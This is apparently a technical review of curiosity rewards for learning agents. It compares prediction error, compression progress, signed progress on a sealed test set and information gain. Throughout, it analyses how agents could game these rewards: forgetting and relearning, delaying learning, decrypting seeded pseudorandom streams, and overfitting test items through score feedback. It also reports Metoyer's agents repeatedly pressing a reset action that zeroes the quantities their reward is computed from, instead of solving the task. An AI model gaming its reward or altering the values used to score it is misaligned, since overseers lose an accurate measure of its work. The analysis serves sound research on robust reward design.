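Hou and colleagues measure error on a logarithmic scale because the logarithm preserves the order of the errors and makes the reward numerically more stable. The logarithm also means that, without noise, total reward has no limit. This is an inference from the formula, and no published experiment reports an agent exploiting the lack of a limit.

The logarithm also makes forgetting more rewarding. If a model's squared error rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the model is almost as useful as before, but the agent earns a reward of 4.6 when the error falls back, provided it wasn't penalized for the rise.

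Computer arithmetic does set a limit. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores numbers near 1 to about seven digits, so squared errors on that scale stop being meaningful around 10⁻¹⁴. Reducing the squared error from 1 to that level would earn a reward of about 32. An exact prediction would have an error of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so a working program needs a lower limit on the error anyway. The designer could set that limit at the smallest error that matters.

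The available evidence suggests learning may stall well before then. In Hou and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, the reward soon faded even for the perfectly predictable image, presumably because the network had stopped making proportional improvements. But the test ran for only 600 steps and had no policy that could have selected transitions where the improvements continued.

### Saving up mistakes

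Schmidhuber, and later Bhaskara and Wang, proposed scoring each update on everything the agent has seen, rather than only on the latest transition. This helps, but the test keeps changing because the agent adds to its history at every step.

In the one-weight example, suppose the agent has visited A and B ten times each, ending at B, and now goes to A. The history now contains eleven visits to A and ten to B. Training removes an error of 2 from each visit to A and adds an error of 2 to each visit to B, so the total error falls by 2. The next visit, to B, makes the counts equal and earns nothing. The agent therefore earns an average of 1 per step forever, half of what it earned when the system scored only the latest transition. The reward persists because every visit to A adds another mistake to the history, and correcting that mistake counts as progress.

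Adding up errors over the history also rewards delayed learning. Over a whole run, Bhaskara and Wang's sum takes the error at each visit, subtracts the final error, and adds up the differences. If the robot visits the kitchen ten times with an error of 8 each time, and the model learns everything after the tenth visit, the total is 10 × (8 − 0) = 80. If the error had halved at every visit instead, the total would be about 16, and the final model would be almost as good.

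The rewards differ because the updates improve different numbers of copies of the transition. In the first case, a single update cuts 8 from each of ten copies. In the second, the first update cuts 4 from one copy, the next cuts 2 from each of two copies, the next cuts 1 from each of three, and so on. The agent therefore earns more reward for the model's learning if it collects more unexplained visits first.

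This sum at least gives no reward to an agent that never learns. If the kitchen error is 8 at every visit and still 8 at the end, the total is zero. But Curiosity-Critic subtracts an estimate of the noise floor instead of the final error. The kitchen's noise floor is 0, so if the estimate is accurate, the agent earns 8 at every visit without learning anything.

| What happens over ten kitchen visits | Error at each visit minus final error | Error at each visit minus noise floor | Final error |
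|---|---|---|---|
| The error halves each time | 15.9 | 16.0 | 0.008 |
| The model learns only after the last visit | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| The model never learns | 0 | 80 | 8 |

If the reward is calculated with the noise floor in place of the final error, the agent earns as much from a model that never learns as from one that learns at the end. Bhaskara and Wang do not report this effect, but it follows from their formulas, though only for an agent that can influence when its model learns.

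They do argue that the critic, which estimates the floor, corrects its estimate as the agent keeps returning to a noisy place. The same correction reduces the reward when the model is stuck, because the critic learns from the error that remains after each update.

How much this helps depends on how fast the critic learns. One version of their method keeps a running average for each cell of the grid and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new value. If that average starts at 0 and the kitchen error is stuck at 8, the robot earns 7.2 on the first visit, about 6.5 on the second, and 47 over ten visits. The total never exceeds 72, however many visits it makes. When the error halves at each visit, the same critic gives about 13 over ten visits, with negative rewards set to zero as in the experiments. The critic therefore limits the reward for not learning, but the robot still earns more when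 its model stays wrong than when it improves.

This correction fails under interference. In the one-weight example, the error immediately after each update is always zero, because the predictor fits whatever it has just seen. The critic therefore rates both A and B as perfectly learnable, and the agent still earns its full 2 per step. Further visits don't change this estimate. An estimate trained on errors measured some time after the update would include the forgetting, but it would then count some of that forgetting as part of the floor.

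Delay could also bring back the problem of the boiler and its timetable, which one-step progress had solved. Reading the timetable earned the robot 3 whenever it looked, so it had no reason to wait. Suppose the system now rescores the whole history after each update, and the model can use the timetable to explain what the boiler did earlier. If the robot first watches the boiler for k steps, with an average error of 1, reading the timetable removes those k errors as well as the 3 for the timetable itself. Seen from the start, this is worth

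(3 + k) γ^k

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best plan is to watch the boiler for about 96 steps before looking, which gives a discounted reward of about 38, compared with 3 for looking at once. Waiting is better than looking at once when γ exceeds 0.75, so at γ = 0.5 the robot should look at once. If the system averaged the error over the history instead of adding it up, waiting would not increase the reward in this example.

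### Discoveries made to order

The robot at the boiler gains by collecting observations it cannot explain while the explanation hangs on the wall. An agent that could create both the puzzle and its solution would not need a boiler. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, published an example of this that Steve Rayhawk had suggested to him the year before. It concerns Schmidhuber's compression reward, which pays for every bit by which the agent shortens the record of its history:

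1. A pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random, turns a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits.
2. The agent watches the sequence. It finds no pattern, so it has to store all 2ⁿ bits.
3. The agent reads the seed, which was within reach the whole time.
4. It replaces the stored sequence with the seed and the generator's program, and earns the difference.

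With n = 20, about a million bits compress to 20 bits plus the length of the program. With n = 30, compression saves over a billion bits.

None of the safeguards considered so far would prevent this. The reward is signed and covers the whole history, the agent forgets nothing, and the record does become shorter. But the seed explains only that one sequence, so the agent can start again with a new seed and earn a similar reward. Under this scheme, the agent earns nothing for watching true noise, but it earns almost one bit for every bit it watches of noise with an available key.

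*Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar thought experiment against Schmidhuber's suggestion that a compression reward would lead an AI to do art and science. The AI would earn more reward from a device that encrypts a stream of identical digits and then reveals the key. The two examples are nearly the same, because encrypting a constant stream is one way to produce pseudorandom bits.

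Looks shows that the trick depends on how the agent measures a description's complexity. Suppose the agent counts only a program's length, not its running time, and can find any program in a very broad class. It can then store the first few bits of the sequence together with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them. This description needs only about n bits and can be written without knowing the seed, so reading the seed later shortens it by almost nothing.

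Next, suppose the measure of a description includes the logarithm of its running time. Trying every seed takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, whose logarithm is n + log n. The measure is about n + log n before the agent reads the seed and about n afterwards, so the gain is at most about log n. For n = 20, that is a little over 4 bits instead of a million.

These two agents are safe because they have enough computing power to search through the seeds, or at least to find the program that would. Looks points out that the compression reward is meant for agents with limited computing power, which can do neither. The sequence also need not be 2ⁿ bits long. A 128-bit seed has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but a million bits generated from it could still be compressed to the seed plus the program that generates them. A real agent could observe a million bits in a short time.

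His remedy is to weight compression progress by the importance of the data. An agent would earn a reward for progress in compressing the knowledge in books or images of human faces, but not for shortening a pseudorandom sequence. He considers this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical, and believes human curiosity already works this way.

Weighting would stop the simplest version of the trick, but the designer has to specify in advance what is important, and Looks gives no procedure for that. A narrow list would withhold reward from discoveries in fields nobody thought to include. A broad list may still allow another version of the trick, since an agent could encrypt the pages of a book and then read the key.

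To the related worry that their measure of interestingness ignores what the data are about, Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that taking account of content amounts to choosing a prior, an assumption about which kinds of data are likely to occur. An experienced agent could expect a noisy recording to stop yielding progress early and a mathematical proof to keep yielding it. This would improve its forecasts of progress, but it wouldn't remove the incentive in Rayhawk's example, because an agent that knew the seed was within reach would correctly predict a large gain.

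Their account even places such cases in its most interesting category, where a new object reveals a shorter description of what the agent already has. A law of physics can do this for years of measurements, and a seed does it for a million stored bits. The number of bits saved does not distinguish the two, even though the law also helps with future measurements and the seed is useless for the next sequence.

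## Scoring progress on data the agent cannot choose

A designer can make the reward distinguish a law of physics from a seed by scoring the world model on data the agent did not collect. In June 2026 Mittal and Gupta proved how much such a reward can pay. They score the model on a sealed test set, a fixed collection of examples that the agent can neither choose, alter nor train on. If E(θ) is the average loss of world model θ on that set, the reward for an update is

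r_t = E(θ_t) − E(θ_{t+1})

The reward is signed, so the agent pays for any rise in the test loss.

### Why no cycle pays

Over T updates the rewards add up to

[E(θ_0) − E(θ_1)] + [E(θ_1) − E(θ_2)] + … + [E(θ_{T−1}) − E(θ_T)] = E(θ_0) − E(θ_T)

Every loss between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so only the first and last remain. This completes the proof, which Mittal and Gupta also wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent produced the sequence of models. If the agent returns the model to an earlier state, whether by accident or on purpose, the rewards and penalties along the way cancel out.

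In the one-weight example, suppose the test set contains situations A and B in equal numbers. After every visit the predictor is off by 2 in the other situation, so the mean error stays at 1 and the alternating agent earns nothing. Alternating would also earn nothing overall if the split were uneven. If 60 per cent of the test items came from A, the mean error would be 0.8 after a visit to A and 1.2 after a visit to B, so each move to B would bring a reward of −0.4 and each move back a reward of 0.4.

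A fixed test set also removes the reward for saving up mistakes. If the set includes recordings of the boiler, reading the timetable lowers the test loss by the same amount whether the robot reads it immediately or after watching the boiler for 96 steps. Rayhawk's trick fails too, because reading the seed lets the agent predict a sequence that is not in the test set.

The penalty for forgetting cancels the reward for relearning only if the system scores every change to the model. If the model trains overnight without being scored and the system takes a new starting score each morning, the agent loses no reward when the model forgets something at night but earns reward when the model relearns it during the day.

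### What discounting changes

A curious agent usually maximises a discounted sum, and then the losses in the middle no longer cancel exactly. Write E_t for E(θ_t). For t of 1 or more, E_t enters the sum with the factor +γ^t from one reward and −γ^(t−1) from the reward before it. Together these make −(1 − γ)γ^(t−1), so over an unlimited run

Σ γ^t r_t = E_0 − (1 − γ) [ E_1 + γ E_2 + γ² E_3 + … ]

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the agent's total is its starting loss minus a weighted average of all its later losses. Forgetting something to relearn it raises some of those losses and lowers none, so it reduces the total. If the test loss rises from 1 to 5 and returns to 1 a step later, the agent loses 4 and then gains 4γ, for a net reward of −0.04 when γ is 0.99. If the loss returns to 1 after 100 steps instead, the net reward is about −2.5.

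Discounting makes the agent impatient. Suppose one plan immediately lowers the test loss from 8 to 4, where it stays, and another leaves it at 8 for k steps and then lowers it to 0. The first plan is worth 4 and the second is worth 8γ^k. With γ at 0.99, the agent should prefer the first plan if the second takes 69 steps or more.

### A test set of limited size

The designer cares about the average loss over everything the test set represents, and a real test set is only a sample of that. Let Ê(θ) be the loss on the sample and E(θ) the true average. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two over all the models the agent can reach. At the start of training, Ê(θ_0) is at most E(θ_0) + Δ. At the end, Ê(θ_T) is at least E(θ_T) − Δ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

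Ê(θ_0) − Ê(θ_T) ≤ E(θ_0) − E(θ_T) + 2Δ

Apparent progress can therefore exceed true progress by at most 2Δ.

This bound does not depend on the number of training steps. The test set gives an inexact estimate of each model's loss, but the estimates for the intermediate models cancel, errors included, so only the errors for the first and last models count. The bound holds even if the agent chooses its last model after a million rounds of feedback, because Δ already covers every model it could have ended with.

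For a finite collection of N possible models, with losses between 0 and R and n test items drawn independently at random, Mittal and Gupta use a standard formula:

Δ = R √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million possible models (N), 10,000 test items (n), losses between 0 and 1, and a 1 per cent chance of failure (δ = 0.01), ln(2N/δ) is about 19.1 and Δ is about 0.031, so the agent's reward can overstate true progress by at most 0.062. With a trillion possible models, that limit rises only to 0.081. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, the largest gap shrank in proportion to n^(−0.527), close to the n^(−0.5) in the formula.

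A neural network can be in far more than a million million states. A small one with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With the same 10,000 test items, the formula then allows an overstatement of about 67, on a loss that cannot exceed 1. The designer would need about 4.4 billion test items to reduce it to 0.1. Mittal and Gupta accept that the bound can become uninformative for neural networks. A network may still not overfit the test set, since training may reach only a small and harmless part of those settings, but this formula cannot rule overfitting out. A designer would have to find a tighter one or rely on experiment.

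### A limit on what noise can earn

When the loss measures how improbable the actual outcome was under the model, the expected loss cannot fall below the outcome's entropy, or inherent unpredictability. The expected loss equals this entropy plus the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The total reward for a run is therefore at most the starting loss minus the entropy.

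A pixel that is black or white with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. A model that starts by giving white a 90 per cent chance has an expected loss of about 1.74 bits, so it can earn a reward of at most 0.74 bits by learning that the two colours are equally likely. A model that starts at 50 per cent can earn nothing.

This floor applies to the true loss. If a model has memorised a finite recording of noise, its loss on that recording can fall below the floor, and the difference counts towards the 2Δ.

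### How the reward compared with others

Mittal and Gupta tested the reward with the scheduler described earlier, which chose training data from 24 learnable families of grid puzzles and 8 sources of random grids. They changed only the scheduler's reward. The accuracies below are averages over 20 runs of 5,000 steps. The "oracle" knew which sources were learnable and ignored the rest.

| How the scheduler chose | Accuracy on test puzzles | Share of choices spent on noise |
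|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| ICM reward | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| All sources in rotation | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| Uniformly at random | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Signed progress on the sealed set | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Oracle | 0.391 | 0% |

Sealed-set progress beat prediction error and the ICM reward in all 20 runs, and RND in 17 of them, by an average of 0.016. It beat random choice by just 0.011, but even the oracle beat random choice by only 0.015, so there was little room for improvement.

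Spending less on noise explains a small part of the scheduler's improvement over random choice. The scheduler cut the share spent on noise by about an eighth, yet it closed almost three quarters of the gap to the oracle. Unless luck played a large part, most of the improvement must have come from choosing better among the learnable families.

The test favours the new reward because accuracy on sealed puzzles is close to what the reward itself measures, and none of its rivals received that kind of feedback. The scheduler also did no planning, so the experiment does not show how a policy that plans ahead would behave.

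### Memorising the answers and guessing them

The guarantee fails if the model can train on the test items. Mittal and Gupta deliberately trained a high-capacity model on them. Its apparent progress was +2.39, which the reward would have recorded as a large improvement, but its progress on fresh data was −1.50, so the model had become much worse.

Keeping the test items secret is not always enough, because a learner can infer something about them from its scores. Suppose a test set contains 200 coin tosses. A learner can find out how one coin fell by changing its guess for that toss and checking whether the score rises. After 200 such trials, it knows every toss in the set but predicts new tosses no better than before. A curious agent receives this kind of information at every step, since its reward is the change in the score.

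In Mittal and Gupta's version, an attacker proposed 8,000 changes to a model and saw only the scores on 200 reused test items. They measured how far progress on those items exceeded progress on fresh data, and compared that gap with the limit of 2Δ, which was 1.64. They then repeated the attack with different rules for releasing the scores.

| How the system released scores | Average gap | Runs over the limit |
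|---|---|---|
| Exact score, same items every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Score on a fresh random subset each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Only when clearly better than the best so far (the Ladder) | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| A single score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The gap of 3.24 is consistent with the theorem because the attacker reached models outside the collection for which the researchers had calculated Δ. A larger test set also helped against the attack. With the same 8,000 attempts, the attack succeeded in every run with up to 800 test items and in none with 3,200 or more. It also stayed under the limit on a test set of the size used in practice.

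The successful defences work by reducing feedback to the agent, which conflicts with a curiosity reward's purpose of providing more. The Ladder, designed for machine learning competitions where entrants can overfit a public leaderboard, shows how severe this conflict can be. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a system that publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by more than a margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The textbook's proof uses a margin of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test items, which is about 0.12 for 8,000 submissions and 10,000 items. If the error starts at 1, an agent rewarded only for published improvements could be rewarded at most eight times during training.

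Smaller margins would allow more rewards but leak more information about the answers. Even the ordinary Ladder leaks too much, according to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), because the best score so far is a clue to the answers, and an attacker can build on it step by step. The zeros in the table therefore apply to only one kind of attack. The paper proposes adding some randomness to the published score.

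*The Ladder* (2015), in which Blum and Hardt introduced the method, points out that people who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. This may be why reusing a test set often does less damage than the theory allows. A curious agent's learning algorithm, however, uses every small change in the score. Still, the agent's policy influences the model only through the choice of training data, which gives it less precise control than the attacker's direct changes.

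### When a bounded reward still misleads the learner

The theorem shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, but not whether a learning algorithm would find it. Two recent studies of a similar reward give reason to doubt that it would.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. The needs grew over time, and the reward was the fall in a total computed from them. This reward cancels in the same way as the fall in test loss, and Metoyer proves the same discounted identity for it. No policy could earn more than 0.75 from it in an episode. The agents also had the task of finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

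Some agents had an extra action that reset all the needs to zero. The best plan was to use it once or twice and then solve the task, which was worth at least 1.46 in total in sampled layouts. Agents learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The failed agents pressed the reset throughout long episodes and collected 93 to 96 per cent of the 0.75. Their other actions remained almost random. Metoyer tested a penalty for pressing in one setting, where all 20 runs succeeded at 0.1 per press but only 3 did at 0.01.

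When the needs grew quickly, some agents without the reset kept dropping the key and picking it up again. Each pick-up brought an immediate reward, but the other two needs stayed near their maximum, so the agents lost reward overall. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 runs ended in this loop. At a faster rate, the agents caught in it averaged a discounted reward of −0.94, far below what solving the task would have brought. No agent in the same task fell into the loop when the learning algorithm left out a step that rescales its training signal. In a second task, the loop appeared early in training and then faded.

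A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used an automated search to find a reward of this type that helped agents learn. Agents solved the task in 20 of 20 runs without the reset, but in only 4 of 20 with it. The search ran without a reset, so it could not have favoured rewards that resist one.

These needs rise on their own, whereas a test loss rises only if the model gets worse, so the failure rates don't apply to curious agents. But Metoyer's agents show that limiting the total reward is no safeguard if the agent can alter the values used to compute it. For a sealed test set, the equivalent of the reset would be replacing the test items with easy ones or altering the stored score.

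Current agent training already takes such precautions. *Tev* (2026) describes environments for long office-style tasks where the score rises as the agent completes parts of the work and falls if it destroys them. The files the agent receives don't include the grading code, and the developers accept an environment only if their attempts to game it score zero.

### What the designer has to know in advance

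The biggest drawback is that someone must choose the test data before the agent has explored. Suppose the designer of the kitchen robot recorded test images only in the kitchen. The robot then finds a garage, and its error there falls from 8 to 0 as it learns, but it gets no reward for this. If training in the garage also raises its kitchen error by 0.5, it loses 0.5 in reward and is therefore penalised for exploring. The best policy is then to stay out of the garage, unless what it learns there also helps it in the kitchen.

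A test set can also measure the wrong thing, even if it covers the right places. Mittal and Gupta say their guarantee does not certify that the test data capture what a deployer cares about. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports this problem in AI tutors trained with a reward for how much a simulated student learned. Whether the reward favoured teaching over telling the student the answer depended on how the system measured learning. The paper concludes that a reward for learning gain is the right objective but not enough on its own.

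Scoring also takes a lot of computation. Giving a reward after every update requires running the model on the whole test set each time, so a set of 10,000 items adds 10,000 predictions per update. Scoring only every hundredth update would take a hundredth of the computation, and the intermediate scores would still cancel in the sum, but the delay would make it harder to credit the right actions.

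Scoring on a small random sample takes less compute but is noisy. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tried it in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, where they trained networks on many tasks at once. One of their rewards was the fall in loss on a sample from the target task, and they found that it tended to vary widely. They also objected to it in principle, because a network early in training cannot yet improve on a hard target task and should train on something easier, for which this reward gives little.

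Their most consistent reward for ordinary training was the fall in loss on the example the network had just learned from. They proved that this reward is biased. To a first approximation, its average equals true progress plus a term that grows with the randomness of the task, which is why the agent in an earlier example kept earning a reward of 0.1 per visit to the random pixel. The reward still clearly beat uniform sampling on a set of 20 question-answering tasks, and they concluded that learning progress is best assessed locally. However, no part of their system could plan to exploit the bias. The local reward worked better for a simple scheduler, but that is little evidence of how safe it would be with a policy that looks ahead.

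### Whether a fixed test can drive exploration

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* offers the best evidence that progress on a fixed set can guide a learner towards useful new data. In it, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) started from mathematics problems that a language model had failed on all of 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, wrote practice problems for another copy, the student. Each round went as follows:

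1. The teacher wrote several sets of 64 problems with answers.
2. For each set, a student trained on it for 10 steps.
3. The system tested the student on a sample of the hard problems, which the teacher never saw.
4. The teacher's reward was the student's accuracy minus that of a student without the extra training, averaged over several repeats.
5. The student went back to its earlier state, unless recent rewards had been high enough for the improved version to become the new starting point.

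The last step also prevents the teacher from earning reward by making a student forget and relearn, because a damaged student is discarded.

The researchers then trained new students on the hard problems and the best practice problems, and tested them on hard problems used nowhere else in the procedure. On one benchmark, students trained on hard problems alone got 9.6 per cent right at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the practice problems raised the score by 9.3 percentage points on that benchmark and by 4.2 on a second. Teachers rewarded for problems of medium difficulty did worse, and one of the three produced problems that taught students little or nothing. Their problems had also become much less varied, with the equivalent of about 11 distinct ideas in 128 questions, compared with 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for progress.

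This teacher did find stepping stones, which Graves and colleagues had thought such a reward would neglect. It had two advantages over a curious robot. The base model already knew a lot of easier mathematics, and some practice sets showed a benefit after ten training steps. But the method took a lot of compute, because every reward required training several students.

A fixed set of problems can measure progress without determining the reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) counts how many hard problems from a fixed set a model solves, which shows when the practice problems written by a second model have stopped helping.

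The total reward from a fixed test set cannot exceed the starting loss, so once the model's loss is near its floor, the agent has almost no reward left to earn. To keep it exploring, someone has to add new test items, but adding them carelessly again gives the agent a reason to put off learning. Suppose the robot can expect garage images to join the test set later. If it learns the garage now, reducing its error from 8 to 2, it can earn only the remaining 2 after the images arrive, whereas it could earn all 8 by waiting.

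Retroactive rewards would remove this incentive to wait, at least without discounting. The designer keeps a copy of the original model and scores it on the test set when new items are added. The agent then receives any reward it missed because those items weren't there from the start. The robot that learned early receives 6 immediately and can earn 2 more. The total reward is the original model's loss on the enlarged set minus the final model's, so the cancellation still holds. With discounting, a later reward is still worth less, so some reason to wait remains.

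Retroactive reward doesn't settle who chooses the new test items. If they come from whatever the agent has found, the agent is again choosing its own test and could fill it with sequences whose seeds it has not yet read. Elmoznino and colleagues proposed a substitute that needs no preset test, but it scores progress on later observations, which the agent's policy selects.

A related line of work requires only that the exploration bonus do no lasting harm to an outside task, and drops the aim of rewarding learning forever. The classic method is potential-based shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus leaves the best policy for the task unchanged if it equals the discounted next value of a fixed function, the potential, minus its current value. With minus the test loss as the potential, the bonus would be E_t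 − γE_{t+1}. Over an unlimited run, the discounted sum of these bonuses is E_0 whatever the agent does, so on their own they give it no reason to learn. Mittal and Gupta's reward has no γ in front of the second loss, so it subtracts an extra (1 − γ)E_{t+1} at every step. This penalty on the remaining loss makes learning worthwhile for an agent that discounts.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a cruder version, which gives the agent any exploration bonus as usual and subtracts the accumulated total at the end of the episode. An agent that fully anticipated the deduction would have no reason to pursue the bonus. If such bonuses help, it is presumably because the learning algorithm responds to them before it has learned about the deduction.

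*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) lets the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced, such as the number of different places it has visited. The paper proves that if the potential is bounded and never falls, the bonus cannot make a policy that is worse at the task look best once learning has settled. A network's test loss can rise, so the negative of the loss does not meet these conditions, but the negative of the lowest loss so far does. A bonus based on the lowest loss would encourage new record lows, as the Ladder does, and would give no extra reward for relearning. It would also not penalize forgetting, so the designer would have to save a copy of the model each time it set a record.

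## Rewarding information gain

A designer who uses a sealed test set has to decide in advance what the agent should learn. An information-gain reward needs no test set, because it measures how far each observation changes the agent's own beliefs. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about how its world works and gives each a probability. After an observation it applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of hypotheses that had made the observation likely and lowers the rest. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, measure what the agent has learned by the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones:

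r_t = Σ_i b_{t+1}(i) log₂ [ b_{t+1}(i) / b_t(i) ]

Here b_t(i) and b_{t+1}(i) are the probabilities of hypothesis i before and after the observation. With base-2 logarithms, the reward is in bits.

Suppose the kitchen robot knows that a closed cupboard holds either cups or plates, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It opens the door and sees cups. The probability of cups rises to 1, and the robot earns 1 × log₂(1/0.5), which is 1 bit. It earns nothing for opening the door again. It also earns nothing for watching a screen of random noise, as long as the noise is equally likely whether the cupboard holds cups or plates, because seeing it then doesn't change the robot's beliefs.

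### Why an ideal agent gains nothing by staying ignorant

The agent can work out beforehand how much it should expect to gain from an action, by averaging over the observations that might follow. Sun and colleagues show that this average equals the mutual information between the hypotheses and the observation, which is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty. If H_t is the entropy of its beliefs at step t, the expected rewards over a run of T steps add up to

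E[ r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1} ] = H_0 − E[H_T]

The intermediate entropies cancel, as the intermediate losses did with the sealed test set. Entropy over a list of hypotheses cannot be negative, so the agent cannot expect to earn more than its initial uncertainty. If it stays ignorant, H_T stays high and it earns less. Discounting has the same effect on entropy as it did on test loss. The robot should therefore read the boiler's timetable straight away.

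Rayhawk's trick with the pseudorandom sequence also stops yielding much reward, because an ideal reasoner can learn at most 20 bits about a 20-bit seed, however long a sequence the generator makes from it.

The total information gain is finite only if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The expected gain from T tosses grows with the logarithm of T, so it has no upper limit. But each further increase of the same size takes ten times as many tosses, and each reflects a more precise estimate of the coin's chance of heads.

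This argument holds only if the agent updates its beliefs exactly and never loses them. Its averages are also over the worlds the agent considers possible, so it applies to the real world only if that world is one of them.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

In 2011 Laurent Orseau described a theoretically ideal agent that has no task and seeks observations it considers improbable. This works in deterministic worlds, where each hypothesis predicts one definite observation, so an observation can be improbable only if it would rule out some hypotheses. In a world with randomness, an observation can be improbable without ruling out any. Orseau said in a 2013 interview with MIRI, an AI research institute, that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*).

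In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) rewarded the agent for information gain instead of improbability. Their agent can consider every environment that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, and gives simpler programs more weight. They proved that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. It also avoids traps it could never leave, since a trapped agent has little more to learn.

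Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, built this kind of curiosity into an agent that also receives an outside reward. The agent considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length, and is more likely to take the next step of an expedition if it expects to learn more from it. They made the prior probabilities of environments fall slightly faster with complexity than usual, so that the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. With a finite amount to learn, exploration fades, and they proved that the agent's performance approaches the best possible in any computable environment if its horizon does not keep growing. The full agent is not computable, but an approximate version did better in a 20-by-20 grid than Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were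 true.

A step in the proof by Cohen and colleagues also implies a limit on information gain in the real world, equal to the agent's initial uncertainty divided by the probability it first gave to the truth. Suppose an agent gives the truth a probability of 1 per cent and its single rival 99 per cent. Its initial uncertainty is 0.08 bits, so the limit is about 8 bits. An observation that reveals the truth is worth log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. The gain can exceed the initial uncertainty because the agent gave that observation only a 1 per cent chance. As the probability first given to the truth approaches zero, the limit grows without bound.

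### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

In a hypothetical example, a robot tosses a coin and considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at first: the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, or with probability 0.1. The movement of the robot's hand actually determines the result, so its policy can choose how the coin lands. Neither hypothesis allows for this.

| Toss | Probability of the heads-biased coin | Information gain | Fall in entropy |
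|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Tails | 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.74 bits | −0.53 bits |
| Both | back to 0.5 | 1.27 bits | 0 |

If the robot alternates heads and tails, it earns about 1.27 bits per pair forever, although its two hypotheses differ by only one bit. After a hundred pairs, it has earned about 127 bits, and its beliefs are the same as at the start.

Changing a belief back counts as a gain because a KL divergence is never negative. Sun and colleagues noticed this in 2011. In a simulation where no agent chose the data, they drew 1,000 samples from a fixed three-outcome distribution and updated a learner's beliefs after each. The sum of the gains from each update kept rising, while the divergence between the initial and current beliefs went up and down.

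The robot can find the loop without planning ahead. When its belief is 0.9, another head gives a reward of 0.10 bits and a tail gives 0.74, so even a policy that considers only the next reward should choose tails, provided it can observe the belief or the last result. An agent that planned with its own hypotheses would not find the loop, because under those hypotheses its hand has no effect on the result. The risk therefore comes from combining a Bayesian world model with a policy that learns by trial and error from the rewards it actually receives, which is a common design.

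A wider set of hypotheses would end this loop. Suppose the robot had given a 1 per cent chance to the hypothesis that its hand decides the result. Each pair of tosses has a probability of 0.09 under either biased coin and 1 under the true hypothesis, so after four pairs the robot would be more than 99 per cent sure of the truth and the rewards would soon fade. But a designer cannot list every way an agent might influence what it observes.

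Another remedy is to reward the fall in entropy itself, which is how *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines information gain. Both definitions give an ideal agent the same average reward, but with the second, rises and falls in entropy cancel along every path, whether or not the hypotheses are right. In the table, the robot earns a total of zero for a pair of tosses under this definition.

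Entropy measures only how confident the agent is, though, so a false belief can also be rewarded. If the coin is fair but the robot throws only heads, the robot becomes almost certain that the coin is biased and earns nearly the full bit. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of something false also loses 0.53 bits as the evidence brings it back to even odds, and it regains them only once it is 90 per cent sure of the truth.

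### Buying back a lost belief

Forgetting creates a similar loop even when the true hypothesis is on the list. Suppose the robot looks into the cupboard through dirty glass and becomes 99 per cent sure that the cupboard holds cups. This earns the robot 0.92 bits. If the belief then decays back to 50 per cent, another look earns another 0.92 bits, and the robot can repeat this as often as it forgets.

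Scoring the forgetting as well would make the problem worse if the system used KL divergence. The drop from 0.99 to 0.5 would count as a gain of 2.33 bits, so the robot would receive more reward for losing the belief than for acquiring it. If the reward were the fall in entropy instead, the robot would lose 0.92 bits when it forgot and regain them when it looked again.

This loop depends on approximation, because exact Bayesian inference does not forget. But nobody can apply Bayes' rule exactly to all the weights of a neural network.

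### Beliefs about network weights

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, made information gain practical for neural networks. Their world model stores each weight as a bell curve, with a mean and a width that expresses how uncertain the weight is. These curves are a variational posterior, which means a simple distribution that training fits as closely as possible to the true Bayesian one. Each round goes as follows:

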